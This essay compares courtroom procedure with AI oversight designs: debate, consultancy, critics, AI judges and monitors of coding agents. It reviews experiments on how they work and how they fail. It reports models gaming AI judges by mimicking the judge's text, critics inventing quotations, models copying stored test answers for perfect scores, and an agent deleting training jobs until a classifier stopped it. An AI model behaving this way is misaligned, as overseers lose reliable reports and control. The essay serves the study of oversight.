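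Balanced order doesn't require two presenters, because one person can alternate between incriminating and exonerating facts. The presenter in the inquisitorial version of the 1972 experiment didn't alternate, so the experiment did not test a single presenter at their best. Engel and colleagues' results suggest that mixing the facts prevents either side from gaining the full advantage of going last, but they do not show that mixing corrects a belief the judge held before the trial.

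The evidence for using a judge who has not investigated comes mainly from the small Mannheim experiments, since none of the students in 1972 investigated anything. Keeping the judge away from the file prevents an early belief from forming, while a second presenter tries to counteract a belief that has already formed. If keeping the judge away from the file works, a second presenter may add little protection against bias, just as it made no significant difference to the unbiased students. Advocates could still be useful for finding evidence.

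It is uncertain whether an advocate can undo the effect of a judge reading the file first. The students in 1972 had heard only about other people's cases, and dissonance theory predicts that a belief based on a whole file is harder to change. One compromise, which Damaska describes as the main approach in continental Europe, is to give the judge a shortened file, with enough to question witnesses but not enough to reach a final opinion.

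## Opposed AI advocates before a judge

Damaska wanted an experiment in which the researchers know what really happened. AI models have made such experiments easy to run, because they can argue hundreds of questions with known answers in front of people or other models.

### A judge alone, with one adviser, or with two

Suppose an AI judge has to decide whether a user authorised a coding agent to delete branches on the server. In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads the log and decides, as a court does when it rules on written documents without a hearing.

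In consultancy, a stronger model argues for one answer over several rounds, and the judge can usually question it. This resembles an application for a search warrant, where a judge hears the police but not the suspect. In debate, two models (often copies of the same one) argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending it.

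Debate resembles a trial with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, but experimenters usually assign the sides at random, so one debater must argue for a falsehood. Random assignment removes the information that an accusation carries in court, where prosecutors should drop cases they find weak. A defence lawyer only has to raise doubt, whereas a debater assigned a wrong answer has to argue that it is true.

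Randomly assigning which answer the consultant defends also makes consultancy look bad. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate in experiments where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes such a consultant does no better than chance. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, notes that the AI judge in an earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Debate can easily beat such a weak baseline, so a fair test also needs to measure how well the judge does alone.

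Early results on debate depended on what the judge could read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between humans and 74% after human consultancy, but with AIs in those roles, debate had no advantage (78%, against 80% for consultancy). In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found a benefit from AI debaters when the text was hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reported mixed results on a wider range of tasks. When the AI judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting a text the judge couldn't read, and an AI judge with the full log has less to gain from debate.

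### People who already have an opinion

Fuller claimed that two advocates stop a judge from settling on a familiar interpretation too early. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a participant judged whether a claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. The participant then either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single GPT-4o consultant, and judged the claim again. The researchers ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

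| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was large among mainstream judges, but among sceptical judges it could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

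In debate, the opposing advocate mainly protected judges who were already right from being persuaded of a falsehood. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates. Debate did not correct more wrong answers than consultancy, as the published figures imply that these judges went from wrong to right in about 15.5% of sessions under both arrangements.

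That protection matters more when an unopposed adviser is wrong more often. In this experiment, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If judges had trusted a more reliable consultant no more and no less than this one, they would have been right more often with it than with debate once it argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time.

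The results for confident judges are less favourable to Fuller. Among those who were at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, 33% changed their minds after debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The sceptics were also right almost as often as the others at the start, so their general views had not biased them much on these claims.

The comparison also differs from the 1972 experiment, in which a single person presented both sides. Rahman and colleagues compared debate only with a one-sided adviser, so they did not test whether one model presenting the best evidence for each answer might help as much as two debaters.

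In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose questions on which a false general belief would mislead people more. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to assume that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research rather than an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and each participant judged a single question. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

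This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the judges who read a debate started below 50% and would have improved by guessing. The percentages imply there were 92 of them, and 92 coin tosses would land at least this far from an even split about 18% of the time. But another group, who read a debate before discussing it with other people, improved from 52% to 63%. Together the two groups were right about 61% of the time after the debate, which is hard to explain by guessing, though it is still modest for questions with two possible answers.

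### AI judges with a belief in their instructions

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates before AI judges. Some judges started with no assigned belief, and others had a true or false general belief written into their system prompt. The table shows three of the judges, all released in 2025.

| AI judge | Accuracy before and after debate, no assigned belief | Accuracy before and after debate, false belief |
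|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 4% → 20% |

Debate made Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 even less accurate when they started with a false belief. When Sonnet 4's assigned belief was true, its accuracy rose slightly, from 91% to 93%. Confirmation bias would have this effect, pushing a judge further toward its starting belief whether that belief was true or false. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its wrong answers but was still wrong four times out of five after the debate.

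A model could treat a belief in its system prompt as an order to play a person who thinks that way, though, rather than as its own belief. Accepting the truth when the debate reveals it would then mean disobeying. Brown and colleagues found a similar problem when they put an expert's note in Sonnet 4.6's system prompt. A more informative test would let an AI judge form its own suspicion from an incriminating log and then hear both sides.

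Rahman and colleagues got a better result when they gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 views of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The personas may have done less harm because they described a whole person rather than assigning a belief that settled the question.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

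In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker AI judge ruled on whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a critic first decided whether it agreed with the solution and then argued for that view, so no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

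The table shows the effect of adding the critic. Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. The last column gives the share of the AI judge's correct rulings in which it had checked the work itself.

| Stronger model and critic | AI judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | AI judge checked the work, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
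| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

In the top three pairs, the AI judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic therefore made them better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter. The gain for the Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt.

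In the bottom two pairs, the critic was no better than the AI judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is more accurate than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions are plausible, but they failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

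AI judges in the top three pairs gave the same ruling in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the opening statements, so a long argument was unnecessary. They were also about as accurate as the critic. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore let it rule, and would need a weaker judge only if the stronger model might be dishonest.

This experiment did not test that possibility, because nobody rewarded the critic for misleading the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the respondent accepted that the format was not adversarial. A critic that is free to agree is closer to a court-appointed expert than to a prosecutor.

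### What happens when a critic is rewarded for winning

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did reward the critic for winning. They trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. When the solver faced the AI judge alone, it learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text made to look like the judge's own. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the solver was trained on the true answers.

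Adding a critic made the AI judge harder to fool, but the critic didn't become an honest reviewer. It was told to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the AI judge rejected one. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the questions. When the researchers weakened the AI judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply helped with the weaker judge but not with the stronger one.

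Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. The researchers had to penalise critiques longer than 50 to 150 words, but this also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect critics trained this way to exploit the AI judge unless developers restrict them. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's view that advocates work for whatever their pay depends on.

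### When the better speaker wins

People are also vulnerable to persuasive style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read debates about four detective stories and name the culprit without seeing the stories. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader.

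The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The true effect is plausibly between 3 and 14 points, and none of the four techniques had a significant effect alone. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary debater using these techniques would probably gain less. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a reader could sensibly take into account.

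Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This appears to be the opposite of the human experiments in which the last evidence counted most, but speaking order may not be the cause. Each story had the same order in every version, and the two stories in which the correct side went first may have been easier.

People choosing between two suspects were right only about half the time. Those who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Looking for physical evidence may help, or some stories may have contained clearer physical evidence. Either way, a judge who can't check the source has to decide which speaker to believe.

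Overconfident language can mislead AI judges too. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) had models check whether AI-written maths problems met a list of requirements. In four of six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone. The researchers found that debaters misled the judge with phrases such as "fundamentally flawed". When the models worked together instead, they did better on average than a single model.

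### Prosecutor and defender as software

Some developers have modelled entire pipelines on a trial. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes one for hate speech, in which a prosecutor presumes that a post is malicious, a defender looks for innocent readings such as satire, and an AI judge compares their arguments with the post. In *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), a prosecution and a defence argue over whether a video is a scam. Software first checks that their citations match the supplied sources. The AI judge then returns to the video, which gives it some protection against a persuasive advocate.

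Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, applied the idea to finding security flaws in code. One model lists possible flaws, another answers as the code's author, a moderator summarises, and a review board rules. With GPT-4o, this mock court scored roughly twice as high as a single model. More rounds of argument brought no further improvement. *TitanCA* (2026) describes a larger system that finds flaws in open-source software and uses this mock court to make the final decision.

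The doubled score is the percentage of pairs of similar functions, one flawed and one harmless, in which the system classifies both correctly. Tossing a coin for each function would succeed on 25% of pairs. The best earlier result that Widyasari and colleagues cite was 12.4%, which is worse than guessing because a model that calls nearly everything flawed, or nearly everything harmless, rarely gets both right. Doubling a score that low could reflect a more balanced threshold for calling a function flawed, with no improvement in telling flawed functions from harmless ones. The review board also used a strict threshold, counting a function as flawed only if it found a severe problem that needed fixing immediately.

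The gain is clearer in fact-checking. *Debating Truth* (2025) reports that a debate system classified claims 2.0 percentage points more accurately than the best earlier method when both had ideal evidence, and 2.6 to 5.8 points more accurately when they had to retrieve the evidence. However, a comparison with a different method can't show how much of the gain came from the opposed roles.

### Equal computation

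A fair test of whether opposed advocates help an AI judge has to give a judge working alone the same amount of computation. A prosecutor, a defender and a judge read the case at least three times in total, and a single judge given three attempts might improve as much as one given advocates. If the single judge is right 80% of the time and its mistakes on each attempt are independent, the majority of its three rulings will be right about 90% of the time. In practice the mistakes overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

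Debate often loses its advantage when it is compared with repeated independent answers rather than a single answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debates among three agents with single answers from 23 small models. Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points higher on three sets of questions. The advantage disappeared when each model answered nine times independently and the researchers took the most common answer.

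*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that a model was usually more accurate, and used far less text, when it revised its own answer alone than when it debated copies of itself. On hard arithmetic problems, a Ministral model was right 48% of the time after revising alone and 21% of the time after a debate that used more than twice as much text.

The amount of computation can also change whether debate or a single model does better. *PACE* (2026) summarises experiments by Tran and Kiela in which debate led by 7.7 percentage points when the models could write only 100 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning. That limit cut off the reasoning of both the debaters and the single model. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single model led by 2 to 3.5 points.

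In many of these experiments, the models compared and revised their answers without a separate judge. The experiments show that debate is often an inefficient way to get a right answer from a model the developer trusts. They are less informative about a weak judge supervising a stronger model that might lie, because the judge can't solve that problem by asking the stronger model nine times. Elasky and colleagues partly addressed this case by adding a second consultant on the programming tasks, and found that the extra computation did not close the gap with debate.

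### When everyone makes the same mistake

Neither repeated answers nor a debate will correct a mistake that every model makes. Discussion can even hide a mistake by removing the disagreement that would have revealed it. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of six AI judges was unanimous on 55% of items before discussion and on 95% after one round. In the full panel of seven, accuracy hardly changed, but every wrong decision became unanimous. Agreement rose nearly 80% as much when the AI judges reconsidered without seeing each other's answers, so persuasion explains little of the rise.

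The choice of models affects which AI judges change their answers when they discuss a debate. When Carro and colleagues used three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 26% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18% of the time. When the researchers drew seven judges at random from five different models, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 11% of the time and corrected a wrong one 28% of the time. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered the panel's accuracy from 49% to 44%. Developers who use several AI judges should therefore record each ruling before any discussion, and use different models if they can.

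## What the judge should see of the accuser's work

Recording each AI judge's ruling before any discussion keeps the judges from influencing one another, but the accuser may already have influenced all of them. A developer who uses separate models to accuse and to judge still has to decide how much of the accuser's work the judge will read.

### Four things an accuser can pass on

If a monitoring model flags the coding agent's deletion of the branches, it can give the judge its verdict, its reasons, the log lines it considers relevant, or just the whole log.

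| What the AI judge receives | Gain | Loss | Bias that can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict alone | A useful hint, if the accuser is often right | There is nothing to check | Deference to the accuser, or a shifted threshold |
| The verdict and reasons | Specific claims to check against the log | An independent first reading | The accuser's interpretation, which the judge may count as extra evidence |
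| Lines the accuser selected | Much less to read | Everything the accuser left out | One-sided selection |
| The whole log and nothing else | An independent reading | Anything only the accuser noticed | Mistakes that both models tend to make |

One-sided selection is the hardest of these biases to guard against. If the accuser passes on the delete command but leaves out the message in which the user authorised it, even an unbiased judge in a fresh context will probably uphold the flag. A judge given bad reasons can at least check them against the log, as some models that Liu and Gao tested did with false warnings. If a log is too long to pass on whole, the developer should shorten it using a program or model that has no access to the flag.

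### Telling a judge to ignore something

A developer could also give the AI judge everything and tell it to ignore the accusation. Courts often expect human judges to ignore something they have seen. An American judge who tries a case without a jury may have to read a piece of evidence to decide whether it is admissible, and then disregard it if it is not.

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave 265 American judges short written cases to test whether they could disregard what they had read. In each case, some judges also read something that the law required them to ignore. Where the judges had to rule on admissibility themselves, the last column includes only those who excluded the evidence.

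| Information to ignore | Decision | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's private talk with a lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| A complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49.1% | 20.0% |
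| A plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | Considered the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| A confession after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

Most of this information clearly influenced the judges. The effect of the fraud convictions was weaker (p = 0.075), and the last two differences could easily be due to chance.

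The judges who excluded a piece of evidence may have differed from the others to begin with, which is the same selection problem as in the Swedish detention study. This difference probably doesn't explain the results. In the case about the private talk, 12 of the 36 judges who heard the tape admitted it. For selection to account for the gap, all 12 would have had to favour the plaintiff before they heard the tape.

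It is unclear why the judges could ignore the confession and the results of the search. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may be more careful with rulings that a higher court is likely to review. In the confession case, the judges may also have compensated by demanding more proof. The search experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points.

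The judges who used the tape were more likely to reach the right result, because on it the plaintiff admitted that he had never asked for the film credit he was suing over. The law excludes such evidence to protect private conversations with lawyers. An AI judge usually has no comparable reason to ignore true information. The experiments still matter for AI oversight because an accusation may be false or may repeat what is already in the log, and telling the judge to ignore it may not remove its influence.

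Wistrich and colleagues recommend that one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence while another decides the case. Two judges could swap these roles from case to case. The disadvantage is that both judges have to learn each case.

In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) tried stronger instructions in experiments with 1,432 Americans acting as jurors in the case of the company safe. Some learned of an illegally recorded phone call in which the accused employee admitted taking the money. The table converts the published odds into percentages.

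| What participants heard | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No recording | 56% |
| The recording, with no instruction | 94% |
| The recording, and an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| The recording, and an explanation of the rights it violated | 83% |
| The recording, and a request to make an effort because ignoring it is hard | 75% |
| The recording, and a bonus for voting like the majority of those who had not heard it | 75% |

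All four remedies reduced the recording's effect, but only by about 30% to 50%. The bonus was a poor test of whether money helps, because most people who had not heard the recording voted guilty. A participant who guessed this correctly would also have voted guilty to earn the bonus.

Information about the employee's earlier crimes had no significant effect in any of five versions, even when nobody told participants to ignore it. The influence of forbidden information may therefore depend on how much it seems to prove.

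An instruction may work better on an AI judge, since the one-line warning that Brown and colleagues tested prevented most of the harmful reversals. But a developer can also start a fresh context without the accusation, whereas a court can't make a human judge forget what they have read.

### Italy's two files

Italian law keeps most of the investigation away from the trial judge. The code of criminal procedure that took effect in 1989 divides the case papers into two files. The prosecutor's file holds the whole investigation, including what witnesses told the police. In serious cases, a preliminary judge reads this file and decides whether to send the case to trial before a different judge or panel.

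The trial judge starts with a much thinner file, which contains the charge, the defendant's criminal record, and records of steps that nobody can repeat in court, such as a search. Witnesses must testify again at the trial. The lawyers on both sides know the full file, so they can use an earlier statement to confront a witness who changes their story. The court may normally use that statement only to assess whether the witness is credible.

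The Italian code sorts papers mainly by type, regardless of which side they help. This limits the accuser's power to select the evidence, and it would be easy to copy in AI oversight. A program could pass every user message, command and output to the judge, and hold back everything the accuser wrote. But an Italian judge with a small file may not notice when both lawyers leave out something important.

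The separation isn't complete. The two sides can agree to add papers to the trial file. A defendant can also choose a shorter procedure, in which a judge decides largely on the investigation file and reduces the sentence if the defendant is convicted.

No one seems to have measured whether the two files made Italian verdicts more accurate. Comparing conviction rates before and after 1989 would not answer the question, because the new code changed many other things and nobody knows how many verdicts were right.

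### Evidence first, context later

Forensic laboratories can't withhold everything that might bias an examiner. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print at some point to compare it with the one from the crime scene. The danger is that someone who has already seen the suspect's clear print will find the same features in a blurred one.

This kind of circular reasoning contributed to the FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom it linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because of an official investigation into that mistake.

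*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the crime-scene evidence and records the result, and how confident they are in it, before seeing the suspect's sample. They can revise the first analysis afterwards, but the procedure limits which changes they may make.

An expanded version covers other expert decisions. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should begin with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. A detective, for example, would watch security footage before reading what an eyewitness said.

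Researchers have documented the bias much better than this remedy. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies of confirmation bias in 14 forensic disciplines. Evidence on the full sequence is harder to find, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* notes that laboratories had received little concrete guidance on using the expanded version.

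Better figures exist for one part of the idea, hiding a colleague's conclusion. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun, and a second examiner often checks the result. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* reports that, in real cases, the second examiner disagreed with the first 42.3% of the time when the second examiner did not know the first conclusion, but only 12.5% of the time when the second examiner knew it. When the examiners disagreed, the one with higher status prevailed more often.

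In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) say that a check by someone who knows the first conclusion is worse than ineffective, because it looks like independent confirmation. They mention a Rhode Island case in which three examiners matched items that could not have come from the same gun. Scientific American partly attributes that failure to checks that were not blind.

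But the field study can't show that the blind examiners caught more mistakes, because nobody knew the right answers. Careless examiners would also disagree more often. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* has the same limitation. In a Houston laboratory, the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 blind firearms checks. They settled every disagreement without a third examiner, but the one who gave way may have been right.

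Hiding the first conclusion is also not enough if the second examiner can guess it. In a 2023 proficiency test, about 280 examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun. None came from that gun. One was easy to rule out, but the examiners wrongly matched the other three 19% of the time. Scurich and Albright report that some examiners had assumed there must be a match.

An AI judge could make a similar assumption. In a fresh context, it can't remember that all the previous logs were flagged, but it would learn that this one was from an instruction to "review this flagged action". Training the judge only on flagged logs might have the same effect. Developers can avoid both problems by using neutral instructions and mixing in unflagged logs.

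### What existing AI systems withhold

Anthropic's classifier sees neither the coding agent's explanations nor the output of the agent's commands. If the server's reply showed that the branches belonged to other people, the classifier would have to judge the deletion without that information.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that divides the work more finely. The paper, from September 2026, is a field report on PROCTOR, which automatically rewrites the instructions given to AI models that review contracts and code. PROCTOR gives each role different information and powers:

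- The Critic sees the cases that a model got wrong and explains why it failed, but may not suggest new wording.
- The Optimizer reads that explanation and drafts a change, but can't run tests or apply the change.
- The Teacher judges the draft against a list of criteria, but can't edit it.
- The Orchestrator runs the tests and applies approved changes. Its automatic checks can reject a change that the Teacher would approve, but the Teacher can't overrule those checks.

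The Critic is not allowed to suggest wording because a model that both diagnoses problems and suggests edits can invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it has already chosen. An accuser who also judges could go wrong in the same way.

PROCTOR enforces these limits by removing access, because models with access to files had earlier found and copied stored answers from previous tests. The copying gave them a perfect score on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without file access. It was discovered because one of the cases was faulty and could not be passed without cheating. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately.

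The Teacher was not a reliable judge. In roughly fifty rounds, the automatic controls stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had lowered the test score after the Teacher approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher had read the proposed wording but had not seen how it worked in practice. Wahi did not compare PROCTOR with a version in which one model held several roles, so the results can't show how much separating the roles helped.

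Wahi also tried to bring an AI judge's code-quality scores closer to a set of reference scores. Four rounds of rewriting the criteria did not increase the number of exact matches. In the next round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and exact matches rose from 23 to 28 of 54 code repositories. The average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 on a five-point scale.

This is weak evidence. Five changes in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time, the original criteria had already produced 25 matches, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Still, asking for reasons first takes almost no extra effort.

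The report ends by proposing a panel of opposed judges. An Examiner would list the facts without scoring them, an Advocate would argue for a high score, a Challenger would argue for a low one, and an Adjudicator would decide. The Examiner's list is meant to stop a judge from collecting only facts that fit its verdict. Wahi has not run this panel, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

### A staged sequence for an AI judge

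The forensic procedure suggests an order in which an AI judge could receive the accuser's work:

1. In a fresh context, the judge receives the log and the rule that the agent may have broken. Nothing reveals whether anyone has flagged the log.
2. The judge writes down what it found and then gives a provisional rating, which a program stores.
3. The judge receives the accuser's reasons and the lines they refer to, but not how confident the accuser was.
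4. The judge gives a final rating. If it has changed its mind, it must explain why and point to the evidence in the log.

Suppose the judge first estimates a 30% chance that the deletion was unauthorised, because the user had asked for a clean-up. The accuser then points to an earlier message saying that colleagues still needed the server branches. The judge finds that message and raises its estimate to 90%. If the accuser had only called the deletion reckless, the judge would have had nothing new to cite and should have kept its estimate at 30%.

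This sequence is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested in full on AI judges, and some of the experiments described above give reasons for caution. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model can stick too firmly to an answer it can see, yet overreact to criticism. A judge that gives a provisional rating might therefore be too reluctant to change it, or might still overreact to the accuser's criticism. The judge could also defer to the accuser and invent an explanation afterwards. A program can check that a quoted line is in the log, but not that the line justifies changing the rating.

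Even so, the stored ratings would show how often accusations change the judge's rating, and in which direction. On logs with planted faults, they would also show whether those changes made the ratings more accurate.

A proper test would attach both true and false accusations to such logs and compare three versions of the same judge. The first would see only the log, the second would see the log and the accusation together, and the third would follow the sequence. If the first did as well as the third, the accusation would add nothing once the judge had the log. If the second did as well as the third, the developer could skip the provisional rating.

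## When separate roles improve accuracy: a worked calculation

Whether a separate judge is worth having depends on how many of the accuser's mistakes it would repeat and how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose a monitoring model checks 10,000 of a coding agent's actions, of which 200 are bad. It flags 90% of the bad actions and 10% of the innocent ones. That makes 180 true flags and 980 false ones, so about five flags in six are wrong.

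An AI judge then rules on these 1,160 flags. The table uses invented figures to compare three judges. The independent judge's mistakes are unrelated to the accuser's. The overlapping judge tends to repeat the accuser's mistakes, as a model ruling on its own flags might. The uninformed judge is a separate model that lacks context, such as the fact that the deleted branches belonged to other people.

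| AI judge (illustration) | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | False alarms | Misses in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 10% | 98 | 38 |
| Overlapping | 95% | 50% | 490 | 29 |
| Uninformed | 70% | 10% | 98 | 74 |

The misses include the 20 bad actions that the accuser never flagged.

### The rule

Replacing the overlapping judge with the independent one avoids 392 false alarms and adds 9 misses. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the change saves 392F and costs 9M. In general, separation pays if

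M / F < false alarms avoided / misses added

For the independent judge, the limit on the right is 392/9, or about 44. The uninformed judge avoids the same number of false alarms but adds 45 misses, so its limit is 392/45, or about 8.7. If the loss from a miss is 20 times the loss from a false alarm, the total loss is 858F with the independent judge, 1,070F with the overlapping one and 1,578F with the uninformed one.

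Some of this difference arises only because the judges differ in strictness. If the overlapping judge raised its threshold until it upheld 10% of the false flags, it would make about 84 misses in all, assuming the usual normal distributions. At that level of false alarms, the uninformed judge makes only slightly fewer misses, 74, while the independent judge makes 38. A developer who mainly wants fewer false alarms should therefore try giving the existing judge stricter instructions before paying for a new one.

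How much worse a miss is than a false alarm varies greatly between uses. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an innocent action, the coding agent usually finds another way after one retry, so a false alarm does little harm. A miss can do much more. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to delete training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs before the classifier stopped it. If such a miss is thousands of times as harmful as a retry, even the independent judge's advantages don't justify its nine extra misses in this example.

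Sometimes false alarms are the bigger problem. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates a break-even point for monitors that interrupt robots. With one robot model, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was about 7%, and its alarms would have been worth acting on only if that rate had been about 1% or lower.

### Rare faults and common ones

The limit depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that are bad. If b is the base rate, and the accuser flags a share h of the bad items and f of the innocent ones, then

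limit = (1 − b)/b × f/h × (drop in false flags upheld) / (drop in true flags upheld)

For the independent judge, this is 49 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.40/0.05, which again gives about 44. The next table changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Limit for the independent judge | Limit for the uninformed judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 888 | 178 |
| 2% | 44 | 8.7 |
| 10% | 8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.2 |

When faults are rare, nearly all flags are false, so a judge that is good at clearing false flags prevents many false alarms and has few chances to wrongly clear a real fault. It is therefore risky to choose a judge by its error count on a test set in which half the items are faulty. On 10,000 such items, the independent judge would make 25 more errors than the overlapping one, but it would make 383 fewer if only 2% of the items were faulty.

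In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured how well existing models do as accusers. They showed the models reference-list entries, some for real papers and some fabricated or altered, and asked which were false. More than half of the test entries were false, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate what share of flags would be right if only 2% of entries were false. The prices are their estimates.

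| Model | False entries caught | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right at a 2% base rate | Price per 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | at least $3.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | $5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | $1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | $0.25 |

The accuser in the example, with 15.5% of its flags right, is therefore somewhat better than Opus 4.7 at this task. The assumption that most flags are false is realistic, and for citations the share of false flags may be even higher than in the example. An audit found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference, and a paper usually cites dozens of works. If the audit found most of the fabricated citations, the base rate is far below 2%. At a base rate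 of 0.5%, only 2.9% of Opus 4.7's flags would be right.

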